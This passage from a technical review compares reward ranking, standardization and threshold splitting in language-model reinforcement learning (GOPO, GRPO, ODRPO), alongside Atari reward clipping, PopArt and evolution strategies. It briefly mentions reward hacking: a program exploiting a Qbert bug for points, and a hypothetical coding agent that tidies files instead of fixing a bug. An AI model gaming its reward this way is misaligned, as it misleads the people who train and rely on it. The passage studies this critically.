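where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Noise reverses a true gap of 0.1σ about 47% of the time, a gap of σ 24% of the time and a gap of 2σ 8% of the time. Yet neighbouring ranks always differ by a full step, which is 0.57 for GOPO in a group of eight.

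These reversals mostly cancel out over many groups. If two responses with a true gap of 0.1σ are always ranked next to each other, the better one leads by 0.03 on average. The near-tie therefore pushes the policy slightly in the right direction, but it also adds as much random variation as a full step can.

The larger the gap between two observed scores, the more likely their order is right. If large and small true gaps were equally plausible beforehand, the percentages above would also apply to observed gaps, so two scores 0.1σ apart would be in the wrong order 47% of the time. Centring gives this pair a twentieth of the weight of a pair 2σ apart, but a rank rule gives both pairs the same weight if the scores in each are adjacent in the ranking. GRPO preserves the relative weights of large and small gaps only within a group.

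### Four kinds of error

The statistical results concern random errors, but evaluators also make systematic ones.

| Error | Example | Effect of ranking the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier | A judge gives a sound answer 1 out of 10 | The answer still falls to last place, but the others move by at most one place |
| Monotone distortion | A reward model exaggerates every gap among good answers | Ranking removes the error |
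| Near-tie noise | Two equally good answers get 7.1 and 7.2 | The difference becomes a full step |
| Systematic bias | Each extra 100 words adds 0.01 to the score | The bias remains wherever it changes the order |

Ranking removes a monotone distortion of scores only if the same distortion applies to every response to a prompt. An evaluator that inflates only the scores of long answers can place a long answer above a better short one, and ranking does not remove this bias.

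Ranking can also magnify a slight bias. If eight answers are equally good and differ only in length, an evaluator that adds 0.01 per 100 words will rank them by length. GOPO then gives the longest answer an advantage of 2 and the shortest −2. GRPO also magnifies the bonus, as it does any small differences when all the scores are nearly tied.

For reward models, the earlier results from Sun and colleagues and from Fu and colleagues support compressing large gaps between scores, but not enlarging small ones to a full step.

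### How consistently a judge scores

Language models used as judges make several kinds of error at once. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write eight responses to each of 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model score every response 16 times from 1 to 10. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all 16 scorings put the responses in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

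The median W was 0.614. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two scorings of the same responses. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs at least 0.9. If a policy update uses one score per response, both the order and the sizes of the scores would therefore be unreliable.

W does not show which kind of error is responsible. Responses from one model to the same prompt may be so close in quality that even a careful judge would order them inconsistently. In line with this, the average scores depended more on the prompt than on the response. However, some responses got a 2 in one scoring and a 10 in another, and the standard deviation for a single response reached about 4.5. This is about the maximum for this scale and requires a nearly even split between 1s and 10s. The scoring instructions may contribute to these swings, because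 they call for the lowest score if a response breaks any of five requirements. A judge that detects a violation only some of the time would give the same response scores at both ends of the scale.

### Splitting a score into thresholds

ODRPO, short for Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization, turns a score from 1 to 10 into a series of pass-or-fail tests. For each threshold k, a response gets 1 if its score is at least k and 0 otherwise. ODRPO standardizes the results at each threshold separately and adds them up:

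Aᵢ = sum over k of wₖ · (passᵢₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here μₖ is the share of the group that passes threshold k, σₖ is the standard deviation of the passes and fails, and wₖ is a weight. Thresholds that all or none of the group pass contribute nothing.

Suppose eight responses deserve 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, but the judge mistakenly gives one of the 8s a score of 1. Seven responses pass each threshold from 2 to 7, five pass at 8, two pass at 9 and none pass at 10. At each of those first six thresholds, the misjudged response gets −2.65 and the others get 0.38. At threshold 8, a pass gets 0.77 and a fail gets −1.29; at threshold 9, a pass gets 1.73 and a fail gets −0.58. If all thresholds have equal weight, the responses that scored 9 get a total of 6 × 0.38 + 0.77 + 1.73, or about 4.8.

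Patel and colleagues also tested two sets of weights. Gini weights favour thresholds that about half of the group passes, and Gini-Median weights also reduce the influence of thresholds below the group's median score M:

wₖ = √k · (0.1 + 4μₖ(1 − μₖ) · exp(−max(M − k, 0)/2))

The table compares the resulting advantages. ODRPO rescales its advantages across the whole batch afterwards, so only the relative sizes within each ODRPO column matter.

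| Score given | GRPO | ODRPO, equal weights | ODRPO, Gini-Median | GOPO ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (deserved 8) | −2.5 | −17.7 | −12.6 | −2.0 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Under GRPO, the mistake cuts the gap between the 7s and the 9s from 2.8 to 0.8. Under ODRPO with equal weights, the gap only falls from 4.6 to 4.4, so the thresholds protect the rest of the group, but not the misjudged response. Its penalty is about four times the gap, compared with three times under GRPO. The Gini-Median weights reduce the penalty to about the size of the gap.

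ODRPO takes the size of scores into account despite the word "ordinal" in its name, so it belongs with the methods that bound or rescale scores. If the judge had given the misjudged response 4 instead of 1, the response would have failed three fewer thresholds, and its penalty with equal weights would have been 9.8 instead of 17.7.

Patel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for splitting scores. They show that with three or more score levels, GRPO's average update isn't the gradient of any single objective, but ODRPO's is. In large groups, ODRPO's objective is a sum over thresholds of (2/π) · arcsin(√P), where P is the policy's probability of passing the threshold. However, the proof doesn't cover their experiments, because the final rescaling across the batch and the Gini-Median weights both break it.

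### ODRPO in training

Patel and colleagues trained two Qwen models on UltraFeedback, with eight responses per prompt and the same 30-billion-parameter judge. They compared ODRPO with GRPO and with MaxRL, which divides by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. In each comparison, ODRPO used the same type of division as the baseline, applied at each threshold. The table shows percentages for each baseline, followed by those for ODRPO with Gini-Median weights. FACTS tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, and the AlpacaEval figures are win rates against the model before training.

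| Policy and baseline | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0 → 20.0 | 56.9 → 58.1 | 64.8 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2 → 16.3 | 53.2 → 57.2 | 66.1 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2 → 13.0 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7 → 13.3 | 55.3 → 56.0 | 64.3 → 66.4 |

ODRPO is ahead in ten of the twelve comparisons, but usually by a small margin. The 14.8% relative improvement that Patel and colleagues highlight is a rise of 2.1 percentage points on FACTS. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 55% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and only the four-point gain over MaxRL is clearly larger than that. The larger model's training reward stayed stable under ODRPO but crashed under GRPO about 60% of the way through the run, which may have lowered the GRPO baseline.

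Splitting the scores accounts for most of the gain over GRPO on the larger model. Across the three benchmarks, GRPO averaged 46.9%, ODRPO with equal weights averaged 47.8%, and ODRPO with Gini-Median weights averaged 48.1%. Equal weights gave the best AlpacaEval result of the three weightings, 59.3%.

Patel and colleagues attribute the improvement to isolating the judge's noise. They tested this by scoring each response up to 32 times and using the most common score, much as RRC takes majority votes on comparisons. MaxRL's best AlpacaEval result was 54.6%, with 16 scores per response, only 1.4 points above its result with a single score. ODRPO exceeded MaxRL's best result with just one score per response, at 57.2%, and reached 59.8% with 32.

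If random noise were the main problem, repeated scoring should have brought MaxRL much closer to ODRPO. The remaining gap suggests that ODRPO also helps in another way, possibly by correcting a mismatch in MaxRL. MaxRL divides by the mean reward, which makes sense when rewards are 0 or 1 because the mean is then the success rate. The mean is also a success rate at each ODRPO threshold, but not on a scale from 1 to 10. Patel and colleagues ran this test only with MaxRL, so it doesn't show how much noise reduces GRPO's performance.

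Repeated scoring also can't remove a systematic bias. Patel and colleagues list length bias among the problems that lead developers to collect more scores, but a judge biased toward long answers will usually show that bias every time it scores them.

### Scoring responses together

Tests of judges outside training support the earlier evidence that language models are better at comparing responses than at grading them one at a time. *MENLO* (2025), which tests judgments of native-like writing in 47 languages, found that judges picked the preferred response up to 18% more accurately when they scored two responses together than when they scored each alone. Giving judges examples of scored responses helped much less.

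Separate scores are a problem partly because they are coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. On 7,000 matched pairs, direct comparison recovered distinctions that the ties had hidden. Ranking the separate scores could not have recovered them, because a rank transform has no basis for breaking ties.

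Direct comparison can also produce an order when two responses hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), the separate scores given to two responses differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges still picked winners, and their choices often changed when the same question was repeated.

Such instability may matter little if the group also contains responses that clearly differ in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows, using a simulation and two sets of human-rated texts, that judges are inconsistent mostly about texts of similar rank, where errors reduce overall accuracy only slightly. If one neighbouring pair in a group of eight is swapped, the rank advantages still have a correlation of 0.98 with the correct ones. But if all eight responses are about equally good, the whole order can be noise.

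*GRRM* applies joint scoring to translation. Its reward model reads all the candidate translations, writes a comparison, ranks them and gives scores that fit the ranking. GRPO then uses those scores, so the method improves the order of the scores and keeps their magnitudes. A group of eight responses needs one written judgment instead of 28 pairwise comparisons.

The paper measured how often evaluators correctly judged which of two translations was better, or that the two were tied. The average covers five general test sets and a hard one with idioms, slang and specialist terms. On the hard set, evaluators had to prefer an expert's translation to a model's to be correct.

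| Evaluator | Scoring | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the hard set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separate | 56.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Joint | 70.1% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Separate | 51.7% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Joint | 67.7% | 81.8% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | Separate | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| GRRM | Joint | 64.4% | 73.9% |

Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 do much better when scoring jointly, though some of their errors when scoring separately are ties rather than reversed orderings. The Bradley–Terry reward model and GRRM both average about 63% on the five general sets, so GRRM's lead comes entirely from the hard set.

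In training, the choice of evaluator mattered much more than these averages suggest. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different evaluators, and another language model graded its translations out of 100. On translation from English into seven European languages, the model scored 65.7 before reinforcement learning. Its score rose to 83.9 with GRRM, slipped to 64.9 with the Bradley–Terry model and fell to 8.2 with a generative reward model that scored each translation separately.

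The policies trained with the last two evaluators often wrote English when asked for another language. Ranking the scores would have corrected this systematic error only if the evaluators had consistently scored the English answers lower. But separate scoring doesn't always lead to this failure. The policy trained with BLEURT, an established metric that scores translations one at a time against a human reference, reached 82.0, close to GRRM's result.

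## What clipped and ranked rewards did in earlier reinforcement learning

Atari game scores contain no errors, so experiments that trained programs to play these games can show what happens when training discards reward size. This effect is hard to isolate when the rewards come from a noisy judge or reward model.

### One learning rate for every game

DQN (deep Q-network), a program from DeepMind, learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Its network predicts the return (the discounted sum of future rewards) for each action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest prediction. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the program, used only the sign of each reward during training, setting positive rewards to 1 and negative rewards to −1. The better-known 2015 version clipped rewards to the range −1 to 1, which has the same effect when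 rewards are whole numbers.

The purpose of clipping rewards was to use one learning rate for all Atari games. High scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). When a network predicts these totals, its errors grow with them, and larger errors cause larger updates. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues calculate in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling the totals quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers.

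With clipped rewards, the program can't distinguish a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but DQN got a reward of 1 for either, so it learned to maximize the number of rewards instead of their total. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that this suits many Atari games, where a player who collects many rewards of any size also scores well. In that paper's experiments, clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the alternatives, but the paper also names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

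DQN clipped rewards because their scale varied across games. That reason hardly applies to GRPO, which already gives every prompt's rewards the same scale. The sign of a reward also had a clearer meaning in Atari, where players gain or lose points, than it does for Bradley–Terry scores, which have no natural zero.

### Rescaling instead of clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted stable updates without changing the goal. Their method, PopArt, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns that the network should predict, and trains the network on

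(return − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the weights W and bias b of the network's last layer:

W_new = (σ / σ_new) · W

b_new = (σ · b + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

These adjustments cancel the change of scale, so the network's predictions, measured in points, stay the same. A 1,600-point ghost still counts 160 times as much as a dot because PopArt applies the same scale to everything in a game. GRPO instead rescales rewards separately for each prompt.

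PopArt and GRPO limit outliers in the same way. If the latest return has weight β in PopArt's running averages, its rescaled value cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β). Setting β to 1/G, where G is GRPO's group size, gives √(G − 1), which is also the limit on GRPO's advantages.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of the gradient in each of 57 games. Excluding the most extreme 5% of games, they found that these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with PopArt. PopArt's rescaling therefore made updates more uniform than clipping did, while keeping the relative sizes of rewards.

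The effect on scores varied widely between games, as this selection shows.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | PopArt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
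| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |

PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the paper reports a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%. The median is the better guide because one game can dominate the mean. A human beats random play at Video Pinball by only 1,411 points, so PopArt's deficit on this scale is about 18,000 percentage points. That is more than its gains on all the other games combined, which is hard to reconcile with the positive mean the paper reports.

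In Ms. Pac-Man, the program trained on clipped rewards treated ghosts and dots alike, while the PopArt program learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the PopArt program learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped-reward program ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the PopArt program's worse strategy partly to steep discounting, which made only the next dozen or so seconds matter to both programs. With such a short horizon, learning from accurate reward magnitudes can lead to a worse strategy.

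The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the program with clipped rewards also clipped its prediction errors, and its game scores came from an earlier paper. Still, the change in behaviour in Ms. Pac-Man is what one would expect from restoring reward magnitudes, and it is a reason for caution about discarding them in language models when the reward scores are accurate. The evidence about stability applies less to GRPO, which has no network that must predict large returns.

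### Ranks in evolutionary search

Evolution strategies search for good parameters without computing gradients through the model. They sample a population of candidates, usually from a normal distribution, give each a score called its fitness, and shift the distribution towards the better ones. Many evolution strategies use only the order of the scores.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, start from the same identity as policy-gradient methods, with a candidate's fitness as the reward. They then replace the fitness with a utility that depends only on rank. With λ candidates, the one in place i, counting from the best, gets

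uᵢ = max(0, log(λ/2 + 1) − log i) / S − 1/λ

where S is the sum of the numerators over all λ places. For eight candidates, the utilities are 0.37, 0.16, 0.03 and −0.06, followed by −0.125 for each of the bottom four. The best candidate counts for more than twice as much as the second, and the rule ignores differences within the bottom half. GOPO instead spaces all eight places evenly. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact choice wasn't crucial as long as it followed the ranks, and that utilities rising linearly with rank also worked.

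CMA-ES, which Hansen (2016) explains in the tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, moves the centre of its search to a weighted average of the best candidates, with larger weights for higher ranks. It also adapts the spread and shape of the distribution it samples from. As with any rank rule, replacing every fitness value with an increasing function of it, such as its cube, leaves every update unchanged. Hansen values this invariance because a result on one problem then extends to every problem with the same ordering.

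Ranks also limit the influence of outliers. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme fitness values distort the gradient, which can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. Suppose seven candidates score about 1 and the eighth scores 1,000. The eighth determines almost the whole step under raw fitness, but it gets a third of the total weight under the utilities above, the same as if it had scored 2. A candidate that scores highest by luck still gets the largest weight, as it does under GOPO.

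*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied this approach to neural networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. Salimans, Ho and colleagues ranked the returns before each update and reported that this removed the influence of outliers and made the search less likely to get stuck in poor solutions early in training. With about the same amount of computation, their method beat A3C, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, on 23 games and lost on 28. These scores don't measure the value of ranking, because the method differed from A3C in nearly every other respect.

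This record is a weaker precedent for GOPO than it may seem, because evolution strategies add up rewards before ranking. Each candidate is a complete policy, and its return already includes every dot and ghost at full value. To do the same with a language model, a developer would rank versions of the model by their average reward over many prompts, so one large improvement could still outweigh several small losses. GOPO instead ranks the responses to each prompt before combining the results across prompts, which is why it favoured the wrong strategy in the earlier voting example.

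### Why ordinal rewards are hard to add up

The order of adding and ranking rewards matters even more within a single game. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man player can take one of two 20-step routes. The first yields a dot at every step, and the second yields only one 1,600-point ghost. The table compares several ways of valuing the routes, without discounting.

| Method | 20 dots | One ghost |
| --- | --- | --- |
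| Add the points | 200 | 1,600 |
| Clip each reward, then add | 20 | 1 |
| Replace each reward with its rank (nothing 0, dot 1, ghost 2), then add | 20 | 2 |
| Add the points, then compress the total | 13.2 | 39.0 |
| Add the points, then rank the totals | Second | First |

We can know that a ghost is better than a dot without knowing how many dots it is worth, so any method that adds rewards has to rely on an assumed number. Clipping makes a ghost worth one dot and adding ranks makes it worth two. Both values lead to the wrong route here.

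The compression in the fourth row is √(total + 1) − 1, a simplified form of a function that *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses in place of clipping. It shrinks large totals, which helps keep updates stable, but keeps their order because it acts after the points are added.

### Counting rewards instead of adding them

In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) avoid setting how much one reward is worth relative to another. They sort rewards into tiers from worst to best and, for each action in each situation, estimate how often each tier will follow. After each step, the program counts 1 for the tier it received, adds the discounted counts it expects for each tier from the next situation, and moves each tier's estimate towards that tier's total. It therefore never adds rewards from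 different tiers together.

To choose an action, the program turns the counts into proportions and calculates the chance that a reward drawn from action a's proportions beats one drawn from action b's:

P(a beats b) = sum over tiers k of pₖ(a) · (share of b's rewards below tier k + ½ · pₖ(b))

The second term in the brackets counts a tie as half a win. An action's value is its average chance of beating the other available actions. In the neural network version, a separate network for each action predicts the counts.

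This rule still makes trade-offs. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the dot route beats the ghost route 95% of the time, because the ghost route yields nothing on 19 of its 20 steps. The method has no explicit exchange rate between ghosts and dots, but comparing proportions has much the same effect as treating a ghost as worth very few dots.

Zap and colleagues tested their method on two standard control problems. CartPole requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot requires swinging a two-part arm up to a target height. They compared their method with ordinary learning from the original rewards and from altered rewards, calculated by subtracting the lowest reward from each reward and dividing by 100. The table shows approximate results for the versions with neural networks.

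| Problem and length of training | Ordinal | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole score, 160 episodes | 150 | 150 | Below 100 |
| Acrobot success rate, 1,000 episodes | Near 100% | Near 100% | 60% |

The ordinal method matched the original rewards and beat the altered ones in both cases. But after 1,000 episodes of CartPole, all three performed about equally well, and after 160 episodes of Acrobot, the original rewards did better than the ordinal method. On Acrobot, the ordinal method also took about twice as long to run.

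The alteration changes the zero point and scale of the rewards but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The experiments therefore show that ordinal rewards can help when the scale is badly chosen, a problem that rescaling can also address. They don't show what happens when the spacing is wrong, and Acrobot couldn't be used to test this because its standard reward takes only two values.

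### Whether an order is easier to correct

Zap and colleagues also argue that ordinal rewards simplify the problem of reward hacking, because a program could exploit only mistakes in the order. They say a designer can correct the order more easily than find the right numbers, but they didn't test this claim. It is plausible for a game with a handful of tiers, which one person can check and reorder. A reward model, however, ranks an unlimited variety of responses, too many for anyone to check and reorder by hand.

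An exploit can also rank first. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes a program that found a bug in the game Qbert and used it to collect points. Ranking the scores would put successful uses of the bug above normal play, because the game counts those points in the score.

Their medical example has a similar weakness. They object that numerical rewards allow several cured patients to make up for one who dies. But under their own rule, a treatment that cures 90% of patients and kills the rest is better than one that changes nothing, just as the coding agent's risky command was better under the rank rule earlier. They note that a policy could avoid the lowest tier altogether, but that requires a rule in addition to the order.

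### One score for a whole response

The adding problem is smaller when training gives a single score to a finished piece of work. *Ranked Reward* (2018) used this approach for combinatorial optimization, the search for the best arrangement among very many possibilities. The program compares the score of each complete solution with a chosen percentile of its own recent scores, such as the 75th. A solution above that threshold earns +1 and one below it earns −1. Ties get +1 or −1 at random, since always rewarding them would let the program collect positive rewards without improving. The threshold rises with the program's performance, much as GOPO's standard does.

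Fine-tuning a language model usually works the same way, with one score for each response. That score already reflects how the evaluator weighed, for example, a factual error against three helpful paragraphs, so a rank rule doesn't have to weigh them. Trade-offs between prompts remain, and the original difficulty returns when a model earns a reward at each step of a long task. Suppose a coding agent gets a small reward for each file it tidies and a large one for fixing a serious bug. If training replaces each reward with its rank and adds up the ranks, the agent may learn to tidy files instead of fixing the bug.

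## Whether removing magnitude stabilizes training

Training can be unstable in several ways. Gradient estimates can vary widely between batches, runs that differ only in their random seeds can end with very different results, and a run can improve for hundreds of steps and then deteriorate. Reducing one of these problems may not reduce the others. For example, a lower learning rate averages out noisy gradients, but it may only delay when a policy starts to exploit its reward model.

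Bounded rewards such as PAR's stabilize the value network in PPO. GRPO has no value network, but Choi and colleagues claim that removing reward gaps makes its learning faster and more stable too. According to their own theorem, though, rank advantages make gradient estimates noisier.

### GOPO's gradient theorem

For a single prompt, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update follows

g = (1/G) · sum over responses i of Aᵢ Xᵢ

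where Xᵢ is the gradient for response i, averaged over its tokens. Choi and colleagues hold the advantages fixed and calculate how much g varies because the Xᵢ vary. If the random parts of the Xᵢ are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the cross terms average to zero and

average squared noise in g = (σ²/G) · (mean of the squared advantages)

Standardization gives GRPO's advantages a mean square of 1. GOPO's advantages are equally spaced between −2 and 2, so their mean square is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), where G is the group size. This is 1.71 for groups of eight, 1.38 for groups of 64 and never less than 4/3. With the groups of eight that Choi and colleagues used, the variance of the noise is therefore 71% higher under GOPO than under GRPO, and its typical size is 31% larger.

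The useful part of the update also grows. In the simple model used earlier to compare ranks with scores, it is about 25% larger under GOPO than under GRPO for eight normally distributed scores. GOPO's updates are therefore larger overall but only slightly noisier in proportion, so a lower learning rate would remove most of the difference.

The main argument for ranks is that a reward model's errors distort the advantages. The theorem takes the advantages as given, so it doesn't account for this noise. Ranks might still make training steadier when a few scores are wildly wrong.

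### Larger steps or better ones

Choi and colleagues link the theorem to the KL divergence. For a plain gradient step with learning rate η,

KL(new policy ‖ old policy) ≈ (η²/2) · gᵀFg

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Doubling the length of a step quadruples the divergence it causes. Choi and colleagues report a steep rise in GOPO's KL divergence on TL;DR and connect it with the faster convergence.

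GOPO's speed-up is hard to interpret. Both methods were trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and compared after equal numbers of steps, so GOPO may have been ahead partly because its policy had moved further from the starting model. A higher learning rate can have a similar effect. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that a larger learning rate gave higher accuracy on grade-school mathematics, along with larger fluctuations during training.

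The stopping rule adds to the problem because it equalizes KL divergence across model sizes but not between GOPO and GRPO. Choi and colleagues stopped training the two larger models when GOPO's divergence reached a level set by a 500-step run of the smallest model. They describe KL divergence as a budget that policies can consume fairly, but if GRPO's policy moved more slowly, it had used less of that budget when training stopped.

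A rough calculation suggests that larger steps account for some of GOPO's speed-up but not all of it. With plain gradient steps and a signal 25% larger, GOPO would make the progress of 200 GRPO steps in 160. With GOPO, the 8-billion-parameter model matched GRPO's final validation reward after 100 of 200 steps on TL;DR and 125 of 200 on UltraChat, and the 4-billion-parameter model did so after 175 of roughly 250 on UltraChat.

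The choice of optimizer could change that estimate. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes each parameter by

η · m / (√v + ε)

Under Adam, if every gradient becomes 1.31 times as large, so do m and √v, and the parameter change stays the same apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε. The larger gradients would therefore not explain the faster learning or the faster KL growth. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a maximum length, would also narrow the difference between the methods. Choi and colleagues don't say which optimizer they used or whether they clipped gradients.

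Adam cannot cancel the effect of larger advantages on the balance between reward and KL penalty. The advantages multiply only the reward part of the gradient, so multiplying them by 1.31 changes that balance as much as dividing β by 1.31. Unless β is 0, the KL penalty restrains GOPO's policy less, which could speed up both learning and drift under any optimizer.

A fair test would divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31, so that the best of eight responses gets 1.53 instead of 2, and leave the other settings alone. It would also compare the policies' quality at equal KL divergence, since policies trained for the same number of steps can drift by different amounts. And it would repeat the training with several seeds. Choi and colleagues varied only the seeds for generating responses from the trained policies, so their confidence intervals don't show whether separate training runs produce similar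 results.

The closest thing to an independent replication is the set of WritingBench experiments by Niu and colleagues. GRPO standardized both the ranks and the raw scores, so both versions had a mean squared advantage of 1, yet ranking still gave small gains. Larger steps therefore probably don't explain all of GOPO's lead, but gains this small need repeated runs to confirm them.

### Whether ranks are steadier in large groups

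Choi and colleagues also argue that GOPO is more robust than GRPO in large groups. They assume that no response's gradient Xᵢ is longer than some constant C. GOPO's advantages are never larger than 2 in absolute value, so its update for a prompt cannot be longer than 2C. For GRPO, they multiply C by the largest advantage in the group instead. With well-behaved scores, that advantage grows no faster than about √(log G), where G is the group size, and they conclude that GRPO's gradients tend to grow with group size.

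An upper limit on the gradients can grow with G even if the gradients themselves do not. A tighter limit on the update's length is C times the average absolute advantage. GRPO's advantages have a mean square of 1, so their average absolute value is at most 1, and the update is never longer than C at any group size. The same reasoning gives GOPO a limit of 1.14C in groups of eight, which falls towards C as groups grow, so by this measure GOPO is no better than GRPO in large groups.

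GRPO's limit on a single advantage, √(G − 1), grows with the group size G. But the update divides each response's contribution by G, so an outlier's maximum weight falls from 0.33 in a group of eight to 0.12 in a group of 64.

### Groups of two

In groups of two responses, GRPO keeps only the signs. Its advantages are +1 and −1 and GOPO's are +2 and −2, so the two methods differ only in scale. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *It Takes Two* that GRPO performed about as well with two responses per prompt as with 16, and that using two cut training time by more than 70%.

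This result is less surprising when the rewards are only 0 or 1. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what several algorithms optimize in that case. Let p be the policy's probability of answering a prompt correctly. The average update is then

w(p) · ∇p

where w(p) is the difference between the average advantage of a right answer and that of a wrong one. It shows how hard training pushes on a prompt at each success rate. With raw rewards, w is always 1 and training raises the average success rate. In very large groups, GRPO divides by a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so w(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)). That is the derivative of 2 · arcsin(√p), which GRPO therefore maximizes in place of p. ODRPO's objective applies the same arcsine function, up to a constant, at each score threshold.

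In a group of two answers with success rate p, a right answer gets +1 if the other is wrong (probability 1 − p) and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer gets −1 if the other is right (probability p) and 0 otherwise. The difference between their averages is (1 − p) + p = 1 for every p. Two-sample GRPO therefore maximizes the plain success rate, although it uses only signs. The table applies Davis and Recht's formula to other group sizes.

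| Group size | w when p is 1% or 99% | w when p is 10% or 90% | w when p is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Very large | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts therefore grows with group size. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this weighting to maximizing the plain success rate. They also note that a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under either objective, because always answering correctly maximizes both. The choice still matters during training, or when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another. In the table, reducing the group from 16 responses to two also roughly halves the average update size on a prompt the model answers correctly half the time.

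*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* found that the quantity GRPO maximizes fluctuated less during training as groups grew. When scores are graded, keeping only the sign of the difference between two scores also discards useful information, as in the earlier forecasting example.

Normalizing rewards may matter less to GRPO's success than it appears. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, traced most of GRPO's advantage to discarding prompts whose answers were all wrong, rather than to normalization. A simpler policy-gradient method that discarded both these prompts and those whose answers were all right was more stable and gained more for a given KL divergence. This suggests that filtering prompts can stabilize training without changing the spacing of rewards.

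### When the scores are nearly tied

Close scores make both GRPO and GOPO sensitive to small errors. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that if each score can be wrong by up to η, the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when the smallest gap between different scores exceeds 2η. In the earlier group with scores from 1.00 to 1.04, errors of more than 0.005 can therefore change the ranking. The paper also shows that an error's effect on standardized advantages is approximately inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation.

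In one study, a student model learned from a teacher's written answers. A critic, a reward model trained alongside the student, learned to score the teacher's answers above the student's. For any given average student score, the critic's Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all the student's answers get the same score, so the loss doesn't encourage the critic to tell them apart. Throughout a 1,500-step run, about 8.5% of groups had a standard deviation in scores below 15% of the overall standard deviation.

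Cui and colleagues responded by trying to make the scores' magnitudes more reliable instead of removing them. They added a penalty to the critic's training that pushed each group's sorted scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution. This cut the share of such groups to less than 2%, and each remaining group consisted of eight identical responses. They then raised the standardized scores to a power greater than 1 before computing advantages, which widens large gaps relative to small ones.

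### Sign-only updates from a teacher model

The most direct experiments on removing magnitude come from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model evaluates every token of it. The advantage of a token is

A = log p − log q

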